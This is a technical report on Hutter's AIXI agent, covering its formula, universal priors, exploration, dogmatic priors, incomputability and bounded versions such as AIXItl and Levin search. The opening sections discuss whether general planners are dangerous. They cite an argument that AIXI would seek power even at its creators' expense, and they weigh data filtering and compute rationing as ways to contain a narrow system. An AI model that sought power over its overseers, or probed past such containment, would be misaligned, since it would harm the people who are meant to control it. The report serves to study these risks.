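# AIXI and the source of danger in general planning agents: algorithm, compute, world models and learned heuristics

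## Agents, environments and the question about danger

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that plans optimally in any environment that a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist now at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, introduced it in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent collects more reward on average, when the average gives simple environments more weight than complicated ones. Other agents may still beat it in particular environments. The definition fits on one line, but no computer can carry it out exactly, and the working programs that approximate it are weak.

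AIXI interests people who study AI risk because it is a general planner that can be written down in full and that looks dangerous in theory. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AIXI's pursuit of reward would lead it to seek power, even at the expense of its creators and whatever rewards they chose to give it. Yet the formula was published a quarter of a century ago and, as far as anyone knows, has harmed nobody. Either the planning procedure is harmless on its own, or something has so far kept it from doing harm.

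### The loop of action, observation and reward

An agent and its environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number. The agent's only task is to collect as much reward as it can. *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008), a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, illustrates the loop with a coin game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player calls zero, one or two heads. A player who calls correctly keeps both coins. The call is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, a call of "one" wins half the time and either other call wins a quarter of the time, so a player who always calls "one" earns 50 cents a round on average.

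The history is the full sequence of actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every possible history. It can ignore the history, as "always call one" does, or use it, as when a player counts heads and switches to "two" if the coins seem weighted. A round of the coin game can go nine ways (three calls, three outcomes), so a policy has to cover about 3.5 billion possible histories after ten rounds. That is too many to write down as a table, so real agents compute each action when they need it.

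Many machine learning methods assume that the latest observation contains all the information the agent needs. AIXI does not assume this, so its definition refers to whole histories. In chess, the current board is nearly enough, but in a negotiation, what the other side said an hour ago matters a good deal.

The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards the agent counts, and changing it can change which agent is judged better. Legg compares a quick agent, which immediately finds a reward of 0.5 and takes it at every step, with a patient agent, which averages 0.1 for 90 steps while it looks for something better and then earns 1 at every step. Over 100 steps, the quick agent earns 50 and the patient agent 19. Their totals are equal at step 162, and by step 1,000 the patient agent leads by 919 to 500. Researchers often replace the fixed cut-off with a discount, which multiplies the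 value of a reward by some factor below 1 for each step of delay. Here the patient agent does better if that factor is above about 0.991.

### Programs and their length

AIXI starts with no knowledge of its environment, so it needs some way to rank guesses. Its ranking rests on the length of programs.

A program is a finite list of instructions, which a computer stores as a string of bits. A universal machine is a computer that can run any program. Legg points out that an ordinary computer would be universal if it had infinite memory and never broke down. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on a universal machine.

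The Python instruction `print("0"*1000000)` produces a string of a million zeros and has 18 characters, or 144 bits. A record of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one in a million of the possible records has a program more than 20 bits shorter than the record. Although the two strings have the same length, the complexity of the zeros is at most a few hundred bits, while that of the coin flips is about a million.

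Size and apparent randomness are unreliable guides to complexity. The digits of π look random, but a short program can print them forever, though Legg says it would be at least ten times as long as a program that prints only ones. The number 2^1000 is enormous but easy to describe, while a much smaller number made up of 100 random binary digits takes about 100 bits to specify.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but any universal machine can simulate any other using a translator of fixed length, so changing the language changes every string's complexity by at most a bounded number of bits. No general method can compute the complexity of a string, because a very short program for it may exist but run for so long that nobody can tell whether it will ever finish.

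An environment can also be a program that takes the agent's actions as input and outputs observations and rewards. Hypotheses about the world can then be ranked by program length. Legg asks what follows 1, 3, 5, 7. Most people answer 9 because they assume these are the odd numbers, but the formula 2n−1+(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4) fits the same four numbers and gives 33. The odd numbers have the shorter program, so a ranking that halves a hypothesis's weight with each extra bit of length favours them. A program ten bits longer gets 1/1,024 of the weight.

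### One procedure for chess, logistics and chemistry

An agent can plan using expectimax if it has a model of its environment that predicts the possible responses to each action and their probabilities. It builds a tree by listing the possible responses to each available action, the actions available after each response, and so on up to the horizon. It then works backwards through the tree, averaging over the responses by probability where the environment moves and keeping the best action where the agent moves.

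The search procedure is the same for every subject. A chess player supplies the rules, a guess about the opponent and a reward for checkmate. A haulage firm supplies road times, vehicles and the cost of late deliveries. For a chemist, the actions are reactions to try, the model predicts their products, and the reward might be the strength of the resulting material. In 2000 Hutter used one formal model to describe strategic games, the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest tour through a set of cities), reducing production costs, inventing new materials and painting pictures that a human judge scores.

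The procedure is general, but whoever supplies the model and the goal must provide all knowledge of the subject. Hutter (2003) made this point in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* by observing that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because even defining those problems precisely is a challenge. He also derived the best policy for an agent that knows its environment completely, but noted that this assumption was unrealistic and was the only reason the derivation was easy.

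A model is also not enough when computing power is finite. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Legg, observes that brute-force search fails in virtually every domain beyond toy problems, including chess, even with more computing power. It attributes the breakthroughs to more efficient search through better starting assumptions, simplified models, and trained estimates of how good a position is, which spare the planner from following every line to its end.

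### Where the definition came from

AIXI combines two older theories. The theory of prediction came from Ray Solomonoff, who attended the 1956 Dartmouth meeting that gave artificial intelligence its name. *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability* (Grace Solomonoff, 2026) dates his invention of algorithmic probability to 1960. *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I* (Solomonoff, 1964), the published version, assigned probabilities to sequences of symbols according to the length of the inputs that make a universal machine print them. The Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov independently reached similar conclusions in 1963 and 1964, and the measure of complexity was named after him. According to the obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, Solomonoff was first, but his papers apparently drew little attention until Kolmogorov began to cite them in 1968.

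In 1978 Solomonoff proved a limit on the method's total prediction error. The error at each step is the squared difference between his predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability. Over an infinite sequence, the expected errors add up to at most about 0.35 times the complexity, in bits, of the process that generates the sequence. For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the total is less than 347. The theorem covers every process whose probabilities a computer can calculate, and the predictor needs no advance information about which one it faces.

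Prediction does not involve choosing actions that affect the environment. Legg contrasts a forecast of the planets' movements, which has no effect on them, with a chess player's moves, which change what happens next. Sequential decision theory, which Richard Bellman and others had developed by the 1950s, defines the best action at every step, provided that the probabilities with which the environment responds are already known. Hutter combined the two theories by replacing the unknown probabilities with a version of Solomonoff's mixture of all computable hypotheses. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) describes the series of papers that followed, which culminated in his 2005 book *Universal Artificial Intelligence*.

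### What it means to know the algorithm

If the best general planner is public and short, is a system that knows it dangerous? The answer depends heavily on what "knows" means, since the word can refer to at least three different abilities.

Stating the algorithm, writing a program for it, and having a program that performs well within the time and on the hardware available are three different things. A student who copies Hutter's equation for AIXI can do the first, and so may a language model whose training text included his papers.

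These abilities occur together in noughts and crosses. The rule is to look at every way the game could continue and choose the move with the best outcome against best play. A beginner can program this in an afternoon, and the program never loses. It also finishes quickly, because there are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill the board. The same rule is also easy to state for chess and fairly easy to program, but the program would not choose its first move within a human lifetime.

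AIXI can be stated in one line, but no exact program for it can exist, so a programmer has to settle for a bounded substitute. Hutter has been open about this. In his 2000 paper he claims to solve a range of problems "formally", and he explains in a footnote that a formal solution is a rigorous definition that specifies the answer uniquely. In 2012 he called AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

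Genewein and colleagues take much the same view in 2026. They call practical algorithms that scale "elusive" and compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough to design a modern engine. They also grant that modern AI has arguably not grown mainly out of this theory. That counts against the idea that the formula is the dangerous ingredient, but it does not settle the matter, because they also find a rough recipe in AIXI, which is to train a very general predictor and then add explicit planning. Developers already have large predictors trained on internet text. Someone worried about the algorithm could fairly reply that a short planning procedure matters much more once others have built the predictor, which is the expensive part.

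Hutter illustrates the opposite view with an imagined humanoid robot that has AIXI for a brain. He notes that it would start with essentially no knowledge of our world and, without a teacher to guide it, would run out of battery.

### Why the answer matters for AI confined to one subject

Suppose a developer wants a system only for chemistry. The developer trains it on reactions and measurements and leaves out text about people, politics and computer security, hoping that a system that knows nothing about people cannot manipulate them. The obvious objection is that planning is not specific to chemistry, so a procedure that can plan a twelve-step synthesis would work equally well for planning a fraud.

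If the ability to state the planning algorithm were enough to make a system dangerous, the developer's filter would be almost useless. The formula has been public since 2000, and the filter would also have to remove decision theory and much of theoretical computer science. Even then, a capable system might work out the one line of mathematics for itself. If danger also requires a detailed model of the world outside the laboratory, then leaving out data meaningfully reduces the danger. Computing power and trained shortcuts would give the developer further means of control, since it can ration computing power and guard the trained shortcuts.

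How far we can trust the filter then depends on how much a system could infer about the rest of the world from chemical data. Solomonoff's theorem guarantees near-perfect prediction from very little prior knowledge, but only for the sequence that the predictor sees. If two hypotheses agree about every measurement in the laboratory but disagree about the city outside, their relative weights stay the same however many measurements come in, so a passive predictor would never learn which is right. An agent might find out if it can order supplies or send messages.

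## The formula for the optimal agent, part by part

AIXI's formula takes the history so far and gives the agent's next action. Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides that shares its title with his 2005 book, presents a version that comes to the following:

```
a(k) = argmax  Σ     max     Σ       ...  max   Σ     [r(k) + ... + r(m)] × W
       a(k)    x(k)  a(k+1)  x(k+1)       a(m)  x(m)

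W = Σ 2^(−length of q), over all programs q that answer
    the actions a(1)...a(m) with the percepts x(1)...x(m)
```

The current step is k, and m is the last step whose reward counts, so the horizon is m − k + 1 steps. Each a is an action, each x is a percept, which consists of an observation and a reward, and each r is the reward in that percept. On the first line, Σ sums over every possible percept, max is the largest value that any action gives, and argmax is the action that gives it.

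The formula is easiest to read from the right. W is the weight of one course of events, from the first step to the last, and the square brackets contain the reward the agent would still collect in it. The alternating maximum and sum signs on the left combine these weighted rewards to select a single action. Hutter also divides W by the weight of the history so far, which turns the weights into probabilities. The divisor is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action is best.

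### A weight for every program

W is the sum of 2^(−length) over every program that would output exactly these percepts if it received exactly these actions. The weights an agent starts with, before it has any evidence, are its prior, and the one used here is the universal prior. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) uses the name more broadly, for any prior that gives every computable environment a weight above zero, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. This broader definition includes some very strange priors, which cause problems discussed later in this report.

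No program may be the beginning of another program, so the weights add up to at most 1. If every string counted as a program, the 2^n strings of n bits, each with a weight of 2^(−n), would add 1 to the total for every length n, and the sum would be infinite. A program must also output each percept before it reads the next action, so no environment in the sum can react to an action the agent has not taken yet.

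The programs contain no randomness, but the sum can still represent games of chance. For the coin game in the previous section, a program can consist of the rules followed by a list of how the next 100 tosses will land. There are 2^100 such lists, and each makes the program 100 bits longer, so together these programs have the same weight as the rules alone. Half of them predict heads on any given toss, so as a group they give heads a probability of 1/2, even after 50 tosses have eliminated all but a tiny fraction of them.

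Hutter traces the sum to Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations and to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest. The universal prior includes all these theories and gives the simple ones most of the weight. Nobody can compute the full sum, because it covers infinitely many programs and some of them never finish. The sum also includes no program for AIXI itself, so the agent cannot consider the possibility that it is part of the world it acts on.

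### How the history changes the weights

The sum counts only programs that reproduce the whole history, so each new percept removes every program that predicted something else. This is a simple case of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. The rule multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability it gave to what happened, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. A program without randomness gives every event a probability of 1 or 0, so the multiplication either leaves its weight unchanged before rescaling or reduces it to 0.

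In a small example of the whole formula, the agent has two actions, L and R, and there are only two possible worlds, A and B. L gives a reward of 0.5 in both worlds. R gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. A's program is 3 bits long and B's is 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their total, 5/32, gives A a probability of 0.8 and B a probability of 0.2.

If the agent takes L, both programs correctly predict a reward of 0.5, so their probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2 however many times it takes L. If it takes R even once, a reward of 0 rules out B and a reward of 1 rules out A.

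Because the sum includes all programs, more than one always fits the history so far. There is always one that also predicts a change later, such as "L gives 0.5 until step 1,000 and nothing afterwards". Specifying the exception takes extra bits, so this program usually has much less weight than the one without it.

### Why the agent explores

If only one step remains, the agent should take L, which gives a certain reward of 0.5. R gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2, or 0.2 on average. With more steps left, the agent can also take R to learn which world it is in and use that knowledge in the remaining steps. The table compares three plans over five steps.

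| Plan | Total in world A | Total in world B | Average, weighted 0.8 and 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L at every step | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| R at every step | 0 | 5 | 1.0 |
| R once, then whichever action pays more | 2.0 | 5 | 2.6 |

Trying R first is the best plan if the agent has at least five steps. Over h steps it yields an average total reward of 0.6h − 0.4, while always taking L yields 0.5h. The two are equal at four steps, and at 100 steps the averages are 59.6 and 50. Each step the agent waits before trying R lowers its average total by 0.1. If the agent discounts future rewards instead of stopping at a fixed step, it tries R first when the discount factor is above 0.75.

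The advantage comes entirely from the order of the max and Σ signs in the formula. Each max stands to the right of the Σ for the percept before it, so the agent chooses each later action after seeing the results of the earlier ones. R is worth trying only because the agent can stop if it fails. If the agent had to choose all five actions in advance, a list with one R would average 2.2, a list of five Rs would average 1.0, and the best list would be five Ls.

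Designers of learning programs often add a bonus for novelty or make the program sometimes act at random, because otherwise it would not explore. AIXI has no such component. Genewein and colleagues describe its exploration as implicit, because an action that is likely to reduce the agent's uncertainty already scores well if the knowledge leads to more reward later. AIXI therefore does not seek out all information. If R gave a reward of 0.1 in one world and 0.4 in the other, the agent would never try it, since L would be better in both worlds and learning which one it was in would not change its choice.

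### What the formula guarantees

AIXI has the highest expected reward under the chosen prior almost by definition. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) defines AIXI as the optimal policy in the weighted mixture of environments, and Hutter mentions in his slides that it can be regarded as "optimal by construction".

Legg and Hutter turned the same average into a measure of intelligence. An agent's Legg-Hutter score is the sum, over all computable environments, of the total reward it can expect in each environment multiplied by 2^(−K), where K is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. In the two-world example, the last column of the table is this score, apart from the rescaling of the weights. The score depends only on what an agent achieves, so it applies equally to a person, a chess program and a thermostat. AIXI has the highest possible score because the score is the quantity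 AIXI maximises.

The example also shows that another agent can beat AIXI in a particular environment. In world A, AIXI tries R first and gets 2.0 over five steps, while an agent that always takes L gets 2.5. An agent told which world it was in would average 3.0. AIXI averages 2.6, which is the highest average possible without that information.

Leike and Hutter prove that computable policies can score arbitrarily close to the maximum, so a high score does not require AIXI. Such a policy could store AIXI's actions for the first million steps in a table and do anything afterwards, if discounting makes the later rewards negligible. The table exists mathematically, but no general method can compute its entries.

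Solomonoff's theory of prediction also guarantees that AIXI's estimate of the reward its own policy will bring converges to the true value. The guarantee covers only the actions the agent takes. In the two-world example, an agent that always takes L predicts its reward perfectly but learns nothing about R.

Hutter also proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal, including one that repeats the same action forever, so the property does not set AIXI apart. For any two policies that act differently at some point, some computable environment gives both the same reward until they first differ, then gives the first policy 1 forever and the second 0 forever. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it cannot be at least as good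 as the first in every environment.

### Why AIXI can go on doing badly

AIXI can't learn to act optimally in every environment, because some environments make this impossible for any agent that starts out ignorant. Hutter gives the example of two worlds in which the first action decides all later rewards. In each world, one opening action brings a reward of 1 at every step and the other brings 0, and the worlds differ only in which action is which. An agent that always opens with the same action therefore gets no reward in one of the two worlds.

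A fairer standard compares the agent's expected future reward with the best achievable from its current position. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if the gap between the two shrinks to zero in every environment, and weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap's average over time does. The weak version allows serious mistakes to continue forever as long as they become rare enough.

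A deterministic policy always takes the same action after the same history. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no such policy meets the strong standard in all computable environments under any computable discount. They take any policy that seems to meet the standard and construct an environment in which it fails.

They start with a world where "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives none. A policy that meets the standard must eventually go up nearly all the time. In particular, after some step T, it must never go down for an unbroken run that covers more than a quarter of the discounted value of the future, which takes 29 steps at a discount factor of 0.99.

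The other world is identical until step T. After that, an agent that completes a long run of downs gets a reward of 1 for each additional down. The policy never completes such a run, so its history is the same in both worlds. On a scale where 1 is the maximum possible, the policy earns at most 0.5 while always going down earns at least 0.75, so the gap never falls below 0.25.

This is the two-world example with a longer experiment. The agent could find out which world it is in by going down for 29 steps, but a policy that kept making that trip in the first world would fail the standard there.

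AIXI does not meet the weak standard either, because it eventually stops exploring. Hutter had conjectured that it would meet the standard, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010. Lattimore and Hutter call the result somewhat surprising, since people normally assume that a Bayesian agent balances exploring against earning reward in a principled way. It does, but the balance is right only on average under its prior, and the agent may stop exploring too soon in an environment to which its prior assigns low probability.

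Lattimore and Hutter show that adding exploration at intervals to an agent like AIXI lets it meet the weak standard under ordinary discounting. The resulting agent is incomputable. No computable deterministic policy can meet the standard, because an environment can simulate any such policy, predict its next action, and reward only a different one. They also find a discount under which no policy meets the weak standard. This discount makes the agent look further ahead as it ages, so an adequate experiment takes longer and longer.

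The impossibility proof for the strong standard depends on there being a step after which the policy never makes the long trip. An agent that explores at random may have no such step. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) describe an agent that explores at random, and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. They prove that it meets the strong standard in every computable environment, including those with randomness, provided that its horizon is bounded. Kim and Lee have since designed an agent that explores at random at a fixed rate and can get as close to the optimum as its designer chooses. Their proof assumes that the agent's hypotheses include a correct description of its own future rewards.

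Meeting these standards isn't always good for an agent, because they don't account for how it got into its current situation. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) points out that an agent that falls into a trap still counts as optimal, since the best possible policy would do just as badly from inside the trap. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp, an exploring agent that Tor Lattimore defined in 2013, has to take actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. AIXI explores too little to have the long-run guarantee, but this may also keep it alive for longer in a hazardous world.

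### The choice of universal machine

The formula depends on the lengths of programs but doesn't specify which universal machine they are written for. This choice can matter, even though changing the machine alters the lengths by only a bounded number of bits.

In the two-world example, the choice of machine changes what the agent does. Suppose that on a different machine A's program still has 3 bits but B's has 13 instead of 5. World A is now 1,024 times as probable as world B. R is worth trying only when the horizon exceeds the ratio of the two weights, so the threshold rises from 4 steps to 1,024. With 1,000 steps to go, the agent takes L throughout, and if it is in world B, it collects a reward of 500 instead of a possible 1,000. On a machine where B's program is two bits shorter than A's, R is the best first action even when only one step remains.

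Eight bits would matter far less to a predictor, because adding them to the description of the process raises Solomonoff's limit on total prediction error by only about 2.8. A predictor with a poor prior still receives the data that correct it, whereas an agent may never take the action that would reveal its error, so the error can last forever. This is why Hutter can say that the choice of machine "does not matter much" for prediction, while Leike and Hutter show that no such assurance can exist for AIXI.

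### Priors that lock in a policy

A longer horizon fixes the problem with the 13-bit program, but some priors are bad at every horizon. We can add a world C to the original example, in which L gives a reward of 0.5 as long as the agent has never taken R. The first time the agent takes R, it gets a reward of 0, and every later action also gives 0.

If C's program has 5 bits, the same as B's, the probabilities are two thirds for A and one sixth each for B and C. Taking L throughout still averages 0.5h over h steps, while trying R first now averages 0.5h − 1/3. Trying R first is a third of a point worse at any horizon, because the possible loss in C grows with the horizon as fast as the possible gain in B. With a 6-bit program for C, the agent would try R if it had more than eight steps left.

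Leike and Hutter generalize this fear of ruin in a construction they call the dogmatic prior. They start with any computable policy and any universal prior, which is a mixture of environments. They then define an extra environment that behaves exactly like this mixture while the agent follows the policy, but never gives reward again once the agent departs from the policy. They mix the two, giving the extra environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number they choose. The result still gives every computable environment a weight above zero, so it meets their definition of a universal prior.

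While the agent obeys, the two parts of the mixture make identical predictions, so no evidence can shift their relative weights. With ε = 0.01, the agent gives about 99% probability to the environment that punishes disobedience. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so even if disobeying would bring the maximum reward in every ordinary environment, its expected reward is less than 0.01. The agent therefore follows the policy as long as the expected reward for doing so is more than 0.01.

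The chosen policy can be foolish. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and a policy that gets only every third bit right. Under a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. The theory of AIXI still holds, since the agent maximises its expected reward and correctly predicts the consequences of its own actions.

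The construction fails for an agent with a horizon of one step, because the agent considers only its next reward and can't be influenced by a threat of later punishment. It also fails when the policy's expected reward is close to zero, because the agent has little to lose by deviating. Leike and Hutter also exempt a class of environments in which the agent can always get back to where it was, so no mistake is permanent. If the agent knows that it is in such an environment and its horizon keeps growing, Bayesian planning becomes optimal in the long run.

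A separate construction applies to agents with a fixed lifetime of m steps. On the modified machine, every program begins with m extra bits, which determine whether the machine reverses each of the agent's first m actions before the environment receives it. All patterns of reversal have equal weight, so the agent expects the same reward whatever it does. Every policy is then optimal, and AIXI's behavior depends only on how it breaks ties. The effect of this prior is easier to remove, because giving the agent a longer lifetime on the same machine makes some actions better than others again.

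The Legg-Hutter score can't neutrally settle which of these agents is intelligent, because it uses a universal prior too. Leike and Hutter show that an AIXI built with one prior can score close to the minimum when measured with another. They also show that any computable policy, including one that does nothing, can score close to the maximum if the measurement uses a suitable prior.

### How much this undermines the theory

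No developer would choose a dogmatic prior by accident, and Leike and Hutter call the machines behind it unnatural, but it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Requiring short translators between the chosen machine and an ordinary one, a rule meant to limit bias, would not rule out every dogmatic prior. With ε at 0.01, programs for the ordinary machine need only seven extra bits to run on the dogmatic one. The translator in the other direction needs little more than a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and ε, so it is short if the policy is simple. The requirement also assumes that we already know which machine is ordinary. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive a preference among machines from how easily they simulate one another, and found that no such preference exists.

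The milder case is more worrying in practice than the contrived ones. A bias of eight bits was enough to raise the threshold for exploring from 4 steps to 1,024, and a bias that size can arise unintentionally, because any programming language makes some ideas shorter to express than others.

In 2003 Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters and argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. In 2015 he and Leike concluded that AIXI is a relative theory because it depends on the choice of universal machine, and that it has no remaining optimality result that is both substantial and independent of that choice. They still allow that it may serve as a gold standard for AI. That seems right for the planning half of the formula, which makes the best use of whatever beliefs the agent has, but the beliefs need some other justification.

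Leike and Hutter prove that for any policy of an agent with a finite lifetime, there is a universal prior under which that policy is the only optimal one. Depending on its prior, AIXI might sit still or seize every resource within reach, and someone who knows only the formula can't tell which to expect. Anyone arguing that AIXI would be dangerous must therefore also assume that its prior is sensible and that its experience has taught it roughly how our world works.

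In practice, a developer would try to get both from data. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice, and suggest collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources and training a predictor on it. The training data would then largely replace the reference language used in the theory, and the agent's behaviour would depend mostly on the trained predictor.

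## Why the optimal agent cannot be computed, and what bounded versions cost

Nobody can compute the weight W, AIXI's sum over programs, because some programs never finish. A program that has printed nothing after a billion steps may print the right percepts on the next step or loop forever.

Telling these cases apart is known as the halting problem, and in 1936 Alan Turing proved that no general method can do it. Suppose a program H could always predict whether a program will finish. A programmer could then write another program that runs H on its own code, loops forever if H predicts a finish, and stops if H predicts a loop. H would be wrong about that program either way, so H cannot exist.

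The agent can still approach W from below. It runs all programs side by side and adds 2^(−length) each time one of them finishes printing the history. The running total never falls and gets as close to W as we like, but nobody can tell how much is still missing. In the two-world example, the programs for A and B have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so with one step left the agent takes L. Suppose that a 2-bit program, which has been running all along, then prints the same history and predicts a reward of 1 for R. Its weight is 1/4, which raises the probability that R is rewarded from 0.2 to about 0.69, so L was the wrong choice.

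### No program can act as AIXI does

Leike and Hutter (2017) prove in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that no program can find AIXI's actions, even one that does not find W, whichever universal machine the formula uses.

They assume, for contradiction, that some program computes AIXI's actions. As in the previous section's argument about computable policies, an environment can then simulate the program and give no reward until AIXI departs from the program's output, then the maximum reward forever. This environment is computable, so it has some fixed positive weight w in AIXI's prior. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, so the future reward it expects from continuing that policy falls towards zero. But this environment has predicted every percept correctly, so the expected reward for deviating never falls below w, on a scale where 1 is the maximum.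 AIXI must therefore deviate at some point, which contradicts the assumption that the program computes its actions.

The halting problem arises from AIXI's prior over all programs, not from its planning. Leike and Hutter also consider an agent that already knows its environment, where the environment is computable and never stops responding. A program can compute actions for this agent that come within any chosen error of the best. It cuts off the tree of possible futures where discounting has made later rewards negligible, then runs expectimax on the remaining tree.

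### Approaching the optimum without knowing how close it is

Some incomputable quantities are limit computable, which means a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converges on the right answer. For example, to guess whether a given program finishes, we can run it and answer "no" until it finishes and "yes" from then on. We can stop at any time and take the latest guess, but we may not know whether it is right.

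Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical work. Their 2015 paper, *On the Computability of AIXI*, gives two reasons why AIXI is not limit computable.

One obstacle is that two actions can have exactly the same value. The estimates of their values may then keep switching order forever, so the guess about which is best keeps changing. Either action would do, but no general method can confirm that they are tied.

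The other is a flaw in how Hutter's 2005 book defined the value of an endless future. Some programs in AIXI's sum eventually stop responding, and the definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and the world continues without further rewards. Under the 2005 definition, the agent chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter replace this definition with one that counts every reward the agent receives.

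With that repair, agents within any fixed error of the optimum are limit computable. Such an agent doesn't need to detect exact ties, because it can keep its current choice until another action looks better by a clear margin. Since the estimates converge, it eventually stops switching.

Leike and Hutter say in summary that AIXI is not limit computable, but their proofs support this less fully than the positive result. They prove it for the 2005 definition, on a universal machine built for the purpose. Under the repaired definition, they prove it only for the optimal agent in one particular environment. For AIXI under that definition, they show that, on some machine, finding its actions is at least as hard as the halting problem. The halting problem is limit computable, so this does not prove that AIXI is not limit computable.

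In 2003 Hutter called AIXI "only asymptotically computable". This is true of the near-optimal versions, but it doesn't make them practical. Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which any agent within 1/9 of the optimum would have to solve the halting problem. After a certain signal, one action gives a reward of 1/2 forever, while the other gives 1 forever if a particular program halts and 0 if it doesn't.

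### AIXItl, step by step

A working agent needs limits on program length and running time. Hutter first considered keeping the sum over environments but including only programs of at most l bits that run within t operations. The agent would still have to examine every branch of the tree of futures. In chess, it would be guaranteed to outdo only players that search the whole tree by brute force within time t, which Hutter notes are very poor players.

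He therefore designed AIXItl, which searches over agents instead of environments. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and prints an action, together with an estimate of the reward it will go on to collect. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Generate every string of up to P bits and check whether it is a valid proof that some program never overestimates its own future reward. Keep the programs that have such a proof.
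2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for up to t operations. If it hasn't answered by then, set its estimate to 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.
5. Add the new percept to the history and go back to step 3.

The proofs are necessary because otherwise a program that always printed a huge estimate would always win. Expected reward here means the average reward under AIXI's prior, and no program can compute that average exactly. But a program can avoid overestimating it by counting only the rewards in environments it has had time to simulate. With more time, it can count more rewards, and its estimate rises towards the true value.

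Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any program that is at most l bits long, uses at most t operations per action and has a proof of at most P bits. AIXItl needs about t × 2^l operations per action, because there are 2^l strings of l bits to consider.

There are about 1.27 × 10^30 strings of 100 bits. A computer that performs 10^18 operations a second would need about 40,000 years to spend one operation on each, and AIXItl would have to do this for every action. A program can't do much in one operation, and allowing each a million would raise the time to 40 billion years. A 100-bit program is also very short. The Python instruction in the first section that prints a million zeros has 144 bits, and spending one operation on every string of that length would take about 50 million times the age of the universe.

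The search for proofs happens only once but takes even more operations, about P² × 2^P for proofs of P bits, because a proof about a program is usually longer than the program. Searching through proofs of just 200 bits would take about 6 × 10^64 operations.

Hutter acknowledges other weaknesses. AIXItl ignores a program that chooses excellent actions if there is no short proof that the program's estimates are reliable. It can also switch programs halfway through a plan, and the new program may be unable to continue it, as often happens when one chess player takes over another's game. Hutter still considers reducing AI to a question of computation real progress. That is fair in theory, but the factor of 2^l leaves much of the computational problem unsolved.

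### Other ways of paying

AIXItl belongs to a family of methods that are general in theory but require extremely large amounts of computation in practice. They differ in what they search and when they do the computation for that search.

**Levin search**, which the mathematician Leonid Levin published in 1973, is for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the factors of a large number. It runs all programs at once, gives each l-bit program a fraction 2^(−l) of the computing time, and checks whatever they print. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) states that if an l-bit program can solve the problem in time T, including the check, Levin search needs at most 2^l × T. For a 50-bit program that takes one second, the bound is about 36 million years.

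Computer scientists usually describe running times by how they grow with problem size, leaving out constant factors. The factor 2^l depends on the program but not on problem size, so in this notation Levin search looks as fast as the best program. Levin search also needs a quick way to check a proposed solution, and Hutter notes that reinforcement learning, the task of collecting reward in an unknown environment, can't be stated as a problem with such a check. An agent usually can't quickly check that an action was the best one.

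**Hutter's 2002 algorithm** drops the requirement for a quick check but needs an exact specification of the problem, such as a slow program that gives the right answers. As *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains, the algorithm searches through proofs instead of programs. It spends 10% of its time looking for proofs that some other program always gives the same answers within a stated time limit, 10% calculating these limits, and 80% running whichever proven program currently has the lowest limit.

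The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations. If someone could prove that a method exists whose running time grows only as n² log n, Hutter's algorithm would already be at most about five times slower than that method on large enough matrices, even though nobody has discovered the faster method.

The qualifier "large enough" matters because the algorithm has a fixed overhead of about 80 × 2^P × P² operations for a proof of P bits, and needs further operations to calculate the time limits. Hutter calls these constants "tremendous". He presents the result partly as a warning about notation that omits constants, even ones as large as 10^42.

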